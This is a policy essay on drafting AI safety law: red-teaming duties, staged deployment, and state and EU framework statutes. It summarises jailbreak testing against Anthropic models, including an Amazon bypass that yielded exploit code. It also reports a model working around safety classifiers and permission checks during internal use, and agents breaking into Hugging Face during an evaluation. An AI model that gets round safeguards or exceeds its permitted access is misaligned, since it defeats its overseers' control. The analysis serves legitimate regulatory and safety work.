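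Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both forms because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended both forms for everyone. The government thought it had to step in even though Anthropic would have satisfied almost any minimum number of hours that a legislature might have set.

A duty of result is closer to what the public wants, but the result depends on who is attacking.

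### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a law required 300 attempts to break a model's safeguards, all of them unsuccessful. If each attempt independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is

(1 − p)^300.

When p is 1%, this comes to about 0.049. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so a clean run gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts, so 3,000 clean attempts would lower the limit to about 0.1%.

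If a model fails on only 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 300 times still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The right number of test attempts therefore depends on how many tries a real attacker would get before the developer noticed and closed the account.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose ten testers each try 30 small variations on a different idea, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 26%. An inspector can count the attempts from the logs, but would need expertise to judge how many distinct ideas they contained.

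Even 300 independent attempts are evidence only about attacks like the ones tried, so 300 failures by amateurs would not show that experts would fail too. An agency can draw virology questions at random from its own bank, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks to draw from.

### What testers have found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives unusually detailed results for one set of cybersecurity safeguards. Some testers attacked Fable 5, and others attacked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, protected by very similar safeguards. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all of the harmful tasks in a field.

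| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | About 100,000 attempts | Two successes, each limited to one of the simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Private competition | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting a method it already had | Completed one difficult task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
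| Anthropic's automated attacker | Repeated runs on a set of short tasks | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks |

A developer free to choose its own testers could have hired 10a Labs for 20 hours and honestly reported no failures, or hired Trajectory Labs and honestly reported a real one.

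The public competition looks like the strongest evidence, but the number of attempts probably overstates how much it tested. By the approximation above, 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak put the rate of such jailbreaks below 0.003%. But Anthropic estimates that the attempts took about 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds each, so a great many were probably variations on one another. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks.

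The UK institute's testing took far less time than the competitions and revealed more. The results aren't directly comparable, because the competitions counted only completed tasks, and the institute warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' relative strength. Still, a statute that measured red-teaming by the number of attempts would have given the institute's few days of work almost no weight. The institute was also still testing when Anthropic released the model, so a statute that requires red-teaming has to specify whether testing must finish before release.

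### What counts as serious

No developer can promise that testers will find nothing, and Anthropic suspects that no model can currently be made perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A duty of result must therefore specify which failures are serious enough to matter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe that severity, which leaves developers unsure which findings to fix first and governments unsure when to act.

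In the Amazon finding, for example, researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It considered the bypass minor, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, so outsiders can't tell whether officials disagreed with the company about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

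After access was restored, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such failures, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five levels, from none to critical. The rating depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it.

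This improves on the word "serious", but two features would cause trouble in a statute with penalties. First, the calculated level is only a minimum, which someone may raise if the formula seems to understate the danger. A developer could fix every failure rated high and then learn that an official had raised a medium rating to high. Second, the rating changes as other tools improve. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a user jailbreaks a model to find a famous software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at the time, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

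That makes sense as a measure of harm, but it means a developer can't rate its own failures without knowing what its rivals' models can do. A statute could solve this by having an agency publish a list of comparison tools every three months and basing each rating on the list in force when the developer received the report.

Anthropic has already changed the standard it uses to report jailbreak results. In June the company reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, instead reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. A regulator comparing the two models would need to know how many lesser failures the testers had found in each.

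### A clause for red-teaming

The most promising approach is to define a result by the effort needed to break it. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes in this way: a safe with a 30-minute rating has withstood that much attack by experts with specified tools. Anthropic set itself a similar target in June, when it said it expected its safeguards to hold up for several days of continuous attack by leading experts. A clause could read:

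> Before a developer gives the public access to a covered model, two teams chosen by the agency shall attack the version intended for release, with all its safeguards active. Each team shall spend at least 400 hours over ten working days trying to complete the 50 tasks in Schedule C. The developer shall give each team automated access and a written description of the safeguards, and shall pay each team by the hour. If either team completes five or more tasks, the developer shall not give the public access until it has changed the safeguards and the same team has completed fewer than five tasks in five more working days. The developer shall report every completed task to the agency.

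The clause specifies hourly pay because good testers who are paid only if they succeed have a reason to leave when the work is hard. Anthropic's private competition was so difficult that the organisers switched to paying participants by the hour to keep them engaged.

A developer knows beforehand what it must supply and what test result will delay the release. It can't know whether it will pass, but a bad result leads only to delay. The agency could fine it for releasing the model anyway, but by then the developer would know the result. A law that fined the developer whenever someone found a serious jailbreak would give no such notice, and would reward companies for hiring poor testers.

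Two inspectors would agree on the hours, the version and the number of completed tasks, provided that the tasks in Schedule C have a clear end, such as taking control of a test computer. They might disagree about whether a better team would have done more, but the clause doesn't require them to decide that. The agency judges how good the teams are when it chooses them, so the duty's effectiveness depends on how well the agency chooses.

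The clause should reduce risk more than a minimum number of hours alone would. But criminals have longer than ten days, and once one of them finds a method that works, they can share it. Safeguards that passed testing in June may be weak by August, so the law also needs to control what happens as more people get access.

### What makes a stage

A stage of deployment is defined by who has access, what they may do with the model, what the developer monitors, and which conditions would permit the next step or reverse the last one. Without those conditions, the developer has a limited release and no commitment about what follows.

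OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 had only some of these parts. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. It looked for signs of misuse and reported no strong evidence of it. But anyone could download the weights at each step, so OpenAI couldn't watch what people did with them on their own computers or take a version back. It also hadn't set a test beforehand for the next release. In August two graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the largest version, so by November OpenAI no longer fully controlled the schedule.

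Drug trials are the usual model for stricter staging. American regulations describe phase 1 trials as typically having 20 to 80 subjects, phase 2 no more than several hundred, and phase 3 up to several thousand. A company must wait 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration before giving the drug to people for the first time. The agency can halt a trial, and the company may not sell the drug until the agency has approved it on substantial evidence that it works. The company has more discretion between phases than people often assume, but each trial's protocol states in advance which outcome will be measured, so a disappointing result is hard to explain away.

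AI releases differ from this in three ways that matter to a drafter. First, the model changes between stages, whereas a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers had Mythos 5 in June. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The group had grown, but Anthropic had replaced the model twice, so what it learned from the early users was partly about a different product.

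AI releases also follow one another much faster. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days and Fable 5.2 after another 69. If a law had required 90 days of limited access, the public would have received Fable 5 only after its successor was ready.

People in a drug trial mostly resemble the patients who will later take the drug, but vetted cyberdefenders don't resemble criminals. A month without incidents among them is therefore very weak evidence about misuse, though it is good evidence about accidents. Early access also gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have a comparable tool.

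### Fable and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again describes one underlying model with two levels of access. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

Who has access is therefore fairly definite, but what they may do is less so, because Anthropic changes which requests it blocks. For Fable 5, it published lists of cybersecurity uses it meant to block or allow, and warned that the lists might change. It tried to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. With Fable 5.1, it let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Each choice may have been sensible, but a law would need a dated list of permitted and blocked uses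 for an inspector to apply.

The conditions for moving to the next stage are the least definite part of a duty to deploy in stages. In June Anthropic announced that it intended to widen access to Mythos 5 soon, which is a plan rather than a condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision that the new model did not cross its next threshold for biological risk, but asks what higher score would have crossed it. Unless people outside the company know that score, they cannot check whether the model belongs at its present stage.

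The events of June also show how hard it can be to reverse a stage. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut everyone out. A law should divide users by something the developer already records, such as whether it has verified an organisation.

Access then returned in steps. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A statute could require that figure before access is restored after any serious jailbreak, and about 300 blocked attempts in a row would establish it. The developer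 would then know on the first day of a suspension what would end it. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, and lawmakers should expect developers to try to reduce that problem later.

### Internal use, open weights and small updates

Three situations test whether the four-part definition works.

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) warned that a model could do harm during internal deployment, when only the developer's staff can use it. Anthropic's August risk report describes a review before internal use begins. For several kinds of misbehaviour, Anthropic considers external use unlikely to cause a catastrophe compared with internal use. When it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task.

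Internal use fits the definition well, since a company knows its staff and can watch everything they do. It is hard to say when internal use starts, because developers run a model constantly while they train it. One workable starting point is the moment the model can first act on a system the developer didn't build for training or testing. The rule also has to cover tests connected to the internet, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

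Publishing a model's weights fits the definition badly. The developer can't monitor people who have downloaded the model, can't get it back, and can't stop them from removing its safeguards. Two of the definition's four parts are therefore missing, and a third, what users may do, can't be enforced. The law can still treat publication as a final stage, but safety then depends on the condition for entering that stage, which should apply to the model without its safeguards. A period of ordinary access beforehand would help, because the developer could find problems while it could still act on them.

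Developers who publish weights would object that holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available to download. The GPT-2 replica gives that objection some support. A drafter could let developers justify a release by comparing it with models already available, but then the least careful publisher would determine what everyone else may release.

Updates are a problem for staged deployment because they are so frequent. The UK document suggests a new risk assessment after further training, or after other substantial changes such as giving a model new tools. If every change restarted the stages, a developer that discovered a jailbreak couldn't block it until the fix had gone through all of them. But a developer could also turn a modest model into a dangerous one through many small updates if none of them restarted the stages. To decide whether an update restarts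 the stages, the developer should therefore compare the new version with the last one that went through them, rather than with the version just before it. A change that only tightens a safeguard should take effect at once.

### A clause for staged deployment

> A developer shall open access to a covered model in this order:
>
> (a) internal: its own staff, from the time the model can act on the internet or on a system not built for training or testing it;
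>
> (b) verified: up to 500 organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked;
>
> (c) public: anyone, on computers that the developer controls;
>
> (d) open: anyone, by publishing the weights.
>
> Before each stage the developer shall file a list of the uses it will block and the records it will keep. The internal, verified and public stages shall each last at least 30 days before the next begins. The developer shall not open a new stage while a failure that the agency has rated high or critical remains unfixed. If the agency notifies the developer of such a failure during the verified or public stage, the developer shall return the model to the previous stage within 24 hours and keep it there until the reported method has failed in 300 consecutive attempts. The developer shall not publish the weights of a model that, without safeguards, exceeds a limit in Schedule D.
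>
> An update starts again at the verified stage if it adds tools, loosens a safeguard, or raises a Schedule D score more than five points above that of the last version to complete that stage. Other updates may take effect at once.

A developer can tell in advance almost everything this clause requires. The main exception is how the agency will rate a failure, but the developer has no duty to act until the agency notifies it of a particular failure, so it can't be fined for guessing the rating wrong. Anthropic says it received less notice than this in June.

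Inspectors would rarely disagree, because access logs record who could use which version on which day. They might still disagree about whether a revised safeguard was looser, since a new classifier can block more requests of one kind and fewer of another. The agency could settle this by running a fixed set of requests through both the old and new safeguards.

It is less certain whether the clause reduces risk. It limits how many people have access to a dangerous model when every test has missed the danger, which no evaluation can do. It also gives defenders a month's head start. But the verified stage will reveal little about how criminals would use the model, and the thirty days inside the company may be the riskiest part of the process if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. The waiting periods also delay the model's benefits.

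### Why stages are easier to specify

A statute can specify staged deployment more exactly than red-teaming, because staged deployment mostly involves things the developer controls and records. The company decides who gets an account, and its logs record when access began. Red-teaming is meant to find out how well the safeguards would resist strangers using methods that may not exist yet. A statute can set the testers' hours, access and tasks, but it can't set how inventive they, or the criminals they imitate, will be.

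A duty to deploy in stages can specify the order of the stages more exactly than the decision to move between them, which still depends on uncertain evaluations and red-teaming. A legislature could avoid this uncertainty by using dates alone. The duty would then be nearly as exact as a speed limit, but a developer could wait out a thirty-day stage without checking anything. It would be better to fine developers for opening a stage early, failing to keep the required records, or failing to reverse a stage when told to, and to use test results only to decide whether the next stage may open.

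## Laws that make developers publish and follow their own safety framework

Instead of enacting clauses like these, the three American states with comprehensive laws on frontier AI (California, New York and Illinois) require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The developer chooses the tests, limits and stages, and the state can fine it for not following its framework. It seems hard for a company to argue that it could not have known what its own framework required.

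California's legislators adopted this design after a more ambitious bill failed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and by the end of August its central duty had gone through three wordings.

### Three wordings of SB 1047

An April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities were those that made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it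 made an honest mistake, it could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it met the bill's other requirements.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because it thought the bill stopped developers from training a model until they had found it safe, and they can't test a model before training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) replied that developers only had to determine whether they could rule out the danger. A developer that couldn't rule it out, which the committee expected to be the usual case, could still train the model once it had cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol.

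The coalition had a better objection to the guidance that developers had to follow, which included "industry best practices" and the standards of standard-setting organisations. It was unclear which practices and organisations would qualify. Wiener answered that the wording was deliberately open because nobody could yet specify the right guidelines for a field that was still changing. The committee accepted the aim but called the language "arguably overly vague", partly because "reasonable" appeared in so many of the definitions. In 2024 developers had barely begun to publish their practices, so they had little notice of what "industry best practices" required.

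In June, "provide reasonable assurance" replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" in SB 1047. The California Legislature defined the new phrase only by saying that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Some opponents still read it as requiring certainty. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* complained that developers would have to guarantee, even before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rightly objected to claims of this kind, since the bill's definition ruled them out.

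Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the more careful complaint that the bill gave no guidance on how much assurance, short of certainty, was enough. If one developer is 90% sure that its model is safe and another is 99% sure, the definition does not settle whether either could give reasonable assurance.

The firm added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly when they carry criminal penalties. This argument was less convincing, because the only crime at issue was perjury. The firm feared that company officers would have to guess which risks to certify and could be prosecuted for omitting one. But Brookings explains that a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating as true something they know to be false. That requirement would have protected anyone who acted in good faith, as the intent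 requirement did in *Ragen*.

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng raised another worry, which the reply about perjury does not address. A developer might release a model with safeguards that seem reasonable at the time. A few years later, when views on AI have shifted, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that the safeguards were unreasonable. This could happen under any law that leaves a jury to decide what was reasonable.

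In August Wiener removed the perjury provision and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, Calvin explained the change in standard by noting that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody could foresee every harm, and that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing tort law. The California Legislature also listed four "relevant but not conclusive" considerations for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The bill therefore treated custom as evidence rather than a complete defence, as Judge Hand had in *The T.J. Hooper*.

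Opponents found this wording vague too. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer could not eliminate the possibility of a disaster. Under the common law it could be, because reasonable care requires only the precautions that are worth their cost. But the common law doesn't specify how small the risk has to be. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped.

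Brookings thought the change to "reasonable care" probably meant less rigour about safety and more legal certainty, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. It is probably right about the rigour, but the gain in certainty was smaller than that history suggests, since almost none of the decisions concern anything like a frontier model.

The final bill would probably have survived a vagueness challenge because it was civil and economic and took its main term from the common law. The August amendments also limited most civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court ruled on the question.

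### The part that survived

From the start, SB 1047 also required developers to have a written protocol. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed this first among the bill's advantages in a letter quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He wrote that companies would have to adopt some protocol, "whose details are up to them", and be honest with the public about it.

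Developers were not entirely free to decide what the protocol said, however. The April, June and final versions all required it to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail that the developer or an outsider could "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. That would have made the duty to follow the protocol definite. In the final version, the protocol also had to contain protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked, so a precise but weak protocol would not have been enough.

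After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. The bill kept the protocol, now called a frontier AI framework, but dropped both of those requirements. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. To meet objections, legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

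New York's legislators also weakened their bill. An early draft would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required a yearly audit, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act contains none of these provisions.

### What the three statutes require

California's main duty is in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights and managing the risks of internal use. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and its group had revenue above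 $500 million in the previous year.

Each time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

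The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this text but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, a change that may turn out to be important. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the Act and collects the incident reports.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it was the first law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's framework requirements. The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied or materially deviated. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the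 fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Framework (from 2028), a report with each new model, and audit results |
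| Follow | Own framework | Own framework | Own framework |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
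| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day.

### The open terms

All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

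Shortly before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the law firm Akerman noted that the bill does not define "single incident", "expert-level assistance", "meaningful human oversight" and several other phrases. It asked, for instance, whether the provision on murder applies only when a model kills people by itself or also when it helps a human killer. Akerman expected a vagueness challenge to be hard to win, because the law is civil and courts have upheld regulatory statutes with terms at least as vague. But it thought the argument was at least plausible, given penalties of up to $3 million.

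These phrases matter more in incident reporting than in the framework provisions. In the framework provisions, they mainly define which risks the framework must address, and a developer unsure whether a risk is catastrophic can simply cover it. In incident reporting, if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two competent safety teams could disagree about whether it does. However, the developer can protect itself by reporting doubtful cases, and New York exempts such reports from public disclosure, so reporting unnecessarily does it little harm.

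The word "reasonable" mostly helps developers. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a developer that honestly overestimates its safeguards is protected if it had decent grounds for its estimate.

### Enforcement and federal law

Only state attorneys general can sue for these civil penalties, and none of the three laws lets private citizens sue under it. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Akerman doubted that courts would seriously consider the Illinois law before mid-2027, because its main duties start in 2028.

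California's definitions may change before then. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to make recommendations on them every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

Congress could also override all three laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to work towards that, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Akerman lists the administration's other options, including a Justice Department task force that looks for cases to join and a proposal to withhold broadband money from states that regulate AI. The Senate draft under discussion in the autumn of 2026 would override state AI laws. Illinois's SB 315 provides for federal rules that exist alongside its own. A developer that follows a federal regime the state has designated as equivalent counts as complying with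 the matching parts of SB 315, but only a regime that includes independent audits can qualify.

### Whether a developer has notice of its own words

A precise framework gives the developer clear notice of what it must do. Suppose a company promises to run a 200-question virology test on each released model every three months, and misses a test. It wrote the rule, could change it, and has the records that show the breach. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Echo Powerline* when it held that a company's own safety manual would have cured any vagueness in the regulation. A court could also order the company to follow its framework. Because the order would refer to specific acts, it would avoid the problem that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*.

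The claim is much weaker for a vague framework. If a company promises only to test its models for biological risks "as appropriate", it knows what it meant but not how the Attorney General will interpret the phrase. An official who may decide what was "appropriate" also has as much discretion as if the legislature had written the phrase itself.

The three laws do not specify whose reading should prevail when a framework is unclear. Courts commonly read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read an unclear penal law in the defendant's favour. Either approach could apply to a framework, because the developer writes it and the state punishes the developer for breaking it. The first approach would give developers a reason to write precisely, whereas the second would let vague wording protect them.

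### The reward for promising little

Even without that uncertainty, the laws favour vague promises. Imagine that the two companies above each test a model in January and don't test it again until September. The first has broken its framework twice and could be fined, while the second took the same precautions and has probably broken nothing. The first company's lawyers will advise it to copy the second's wording. Some frameworks, such as xAI's, were worded this cautiously before these laws took effect.

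New York requires frameworks to be detailed, which partly addresses this problem. If a developer promised only "appropriate testing", its framework might not comply, and the state can fine a developer for failing to publish a compliant one. But the Act's definition of a framework doesn't specify how much detail is enough. The Act lets the state's new office make rules, and a rule on this would make the standard more definite than any other rule the office could write.

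The laws also set no minimum standard for these frameworks. A developer could promise, in great detail, to hold back a model only if it scored 99% on a test where every model so far has scored lower. The developer would know exactly what its duty was and would comply with it, but the public would be no safer. Legislators seem to have been aware of this gap. The California Legislature acknowledged in its Act's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York's legislature repeated the phrase in its own findings, but neither Act makes due care a duty.

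That duty remains in tort law. New York's Act adds to a developer's other legal obligations without replacing them, and a plaintiff could use a broken framework as evidence of negligence. Akerman considers it an open question whether private litigants can use violations of the Illinois law to support other claims, such as those under consumer protection statutes. The developer therefore still has a minimum standard to meet, but it is as uncertain as it was before.

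### The European alternative

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also tells developers to write their own frameworks, but it differs in measuring them against a standard outside the company. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and many of the chapter's evaluation provisions use the same phrase. The Code defines best practice as the methods that developers of the most capable models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. It also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

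The Code deals with the two companies in the virology example much better than the American laws do. A promise to test "as appropriate" would not satisfy it if leading developers were testing more rigorously. The Code also does not let an industry's ordinary habits set the limit, which the First Circuit feared would happen under a custom test.

However, this makes the duty less definite. A developer can read its own framework but not its rivals' unpublished methods, and the forefront of the field may move during an evaluation.

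European procedure gives developers some of the warning that the Code's wording does not. Signatories submit their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, which can object before anything goes wrong. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and only after sending the developer its preliminary findings and hearing its answer. However, the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders can learn less from it than from California's law.

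### Rewriting the promise

A developer bound by its own framework can also change it. In all three states, it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The new version can be less strict than the old one, and nobody has to approve it. A developer could drop a commitment to pause from its statutory framework, as Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

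A company might also use the 30 days allowed for publishing changes to release a model that its published framework forbids. Suppose the framework forbids release above a certain test score, and a new model exceeds it. The company raises the limit on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the change four weeks later. One could argue that the published version stays binding until the company publishes a replacement, which is the better reading of a duty to publish a framework and comply with it. But the text does not settle the matter, and the company would say that it followed the framework in force on the day of release.

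Legislators could fix both this and the reward for vagueness with a short amendment:

> A framework shall state each commitment in enough detail for an outside auditor to determine whether the developer has kept it. A change that relaxes a commitment shall take effect 30 days after the developer publishes it and shall not apply to a model the developer has already begun to test.

The first sentence restores the requirement that California dropped with SB 1047. The second lets a developer tighten its safeguards immediately but prevents it from moving a limit after seeing the score. Lawyers could still dispute whether a complicated change relaxes a commitment, and a company could still make precise promises that are too easy to keep.

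### What publication adds

Defenders of these laws can reply that publishing a weak framework does a company some harm. Journalists, customers, insurers and rivals can compare it with other companies' frameworks, as METR did with the twelve policies published by December 2025. A company that wants to promise less than its competitors has to do so publicly and give a reason.

Publication also gives courts some of the evidence they would need to identify an industry custom. The laws will produce a dated series of frameworks, justifications and risk summaries from every large developer. A jury judging a release in March 2027 could then see which companies had by then promised to run a particular test, without relying on an expert who knew only one or two of those companies. The final version of SB 1047 called for courts to make this comparison when there was much less to compare.

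The record will have gaps. A framework states only what a developer intends to do. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The states' annual incident reports will be anonymised, so readers will not be able to match an incident to the framework that failed to prevent it.

Illinois's audits are the best remedy for that last weakness, because they should show what companies actually did. Trade groups object that no settled standards exist for such audits. TechNet, which represents technology executives, warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", and the head of Chamber of Progress described the regime as "all liability and no standards" (both quoted by Akerman). The objection is only partly right, because an auditor needs no national standard to check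 whether a company ran the tests it promised on the dates it promised. The auditor's judgement becomes subjective when the company has worded its promise vaguely.

Even a complete record might show that the industry's custom is undemanding. If companies learn from the first few penalties to promise only what is "appropriate", most frameworks could contain that word by 2028. A court that deferred to custom would have to accept that promise as the standard of care, but a court applying ordinary negligence could treat the same documents as evidence of how little the industry was willing to commit to, and still find that a careful developer would have done more.

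## Rules, safe harbours and outside verifiers

California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide what to promise in its framework. A legislature that wants more definite duties but doesn't trust developers to write them can get them from a standards body, an agency or a licensed private verifier. Whichever it chooses, someone has to bear the loss when the rules fall behind the technology.

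### When to decide beforehand

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between a rule and a general duty as a question of when to give the law its content. A rule costs more to write, but it saves money whenever a company works out what the law requires or a court applies it. In simplified form, if a rule costs F more to write, saves s each time someone uses it, and lasts for n uses, it is worth writing when

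F < n × s.

A speed limit easily passes this test because millions of drivers use it every day, but a rule for frontier AI has far fewer users. Suppose an agency spends $5 million writing a testing rule that saves developers $100,000 in legal and expert advice per release. If twelve developers each release four models a year, the rule saves $4.8 million annually. It doesn't quite recover its cost if it is obsolete after one year, but it saves nearly three times its cost if it lasts for three.

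That calculation leaves out accidents. A general duty becomes more definite as courts decide cases, but AI catastrophes will probably be too rare for precedents to accumulate, and the first precedent would come too late for the victims of the catastrophe that led to it. So although the small number of firms weakens the case for specifying the duty in advance, the rarity and size of the harm strengthen it. The speed of change mostly affects who should write the rules, because an agency or standards body can revise them faster than a legislature can.

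Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, argues that a good rule uses clear words, is simple to apply and fits its purpose, but that improving one of these qualities often harms another. Diver's example is a rule for airline pilots. A ban on flying after 60 is clear and simple, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets unfit pilots of 59 keep flying. A ban on anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the purpose but is unclear. A long set of medical tables is clear and fits fairly well, but is hard to apply.

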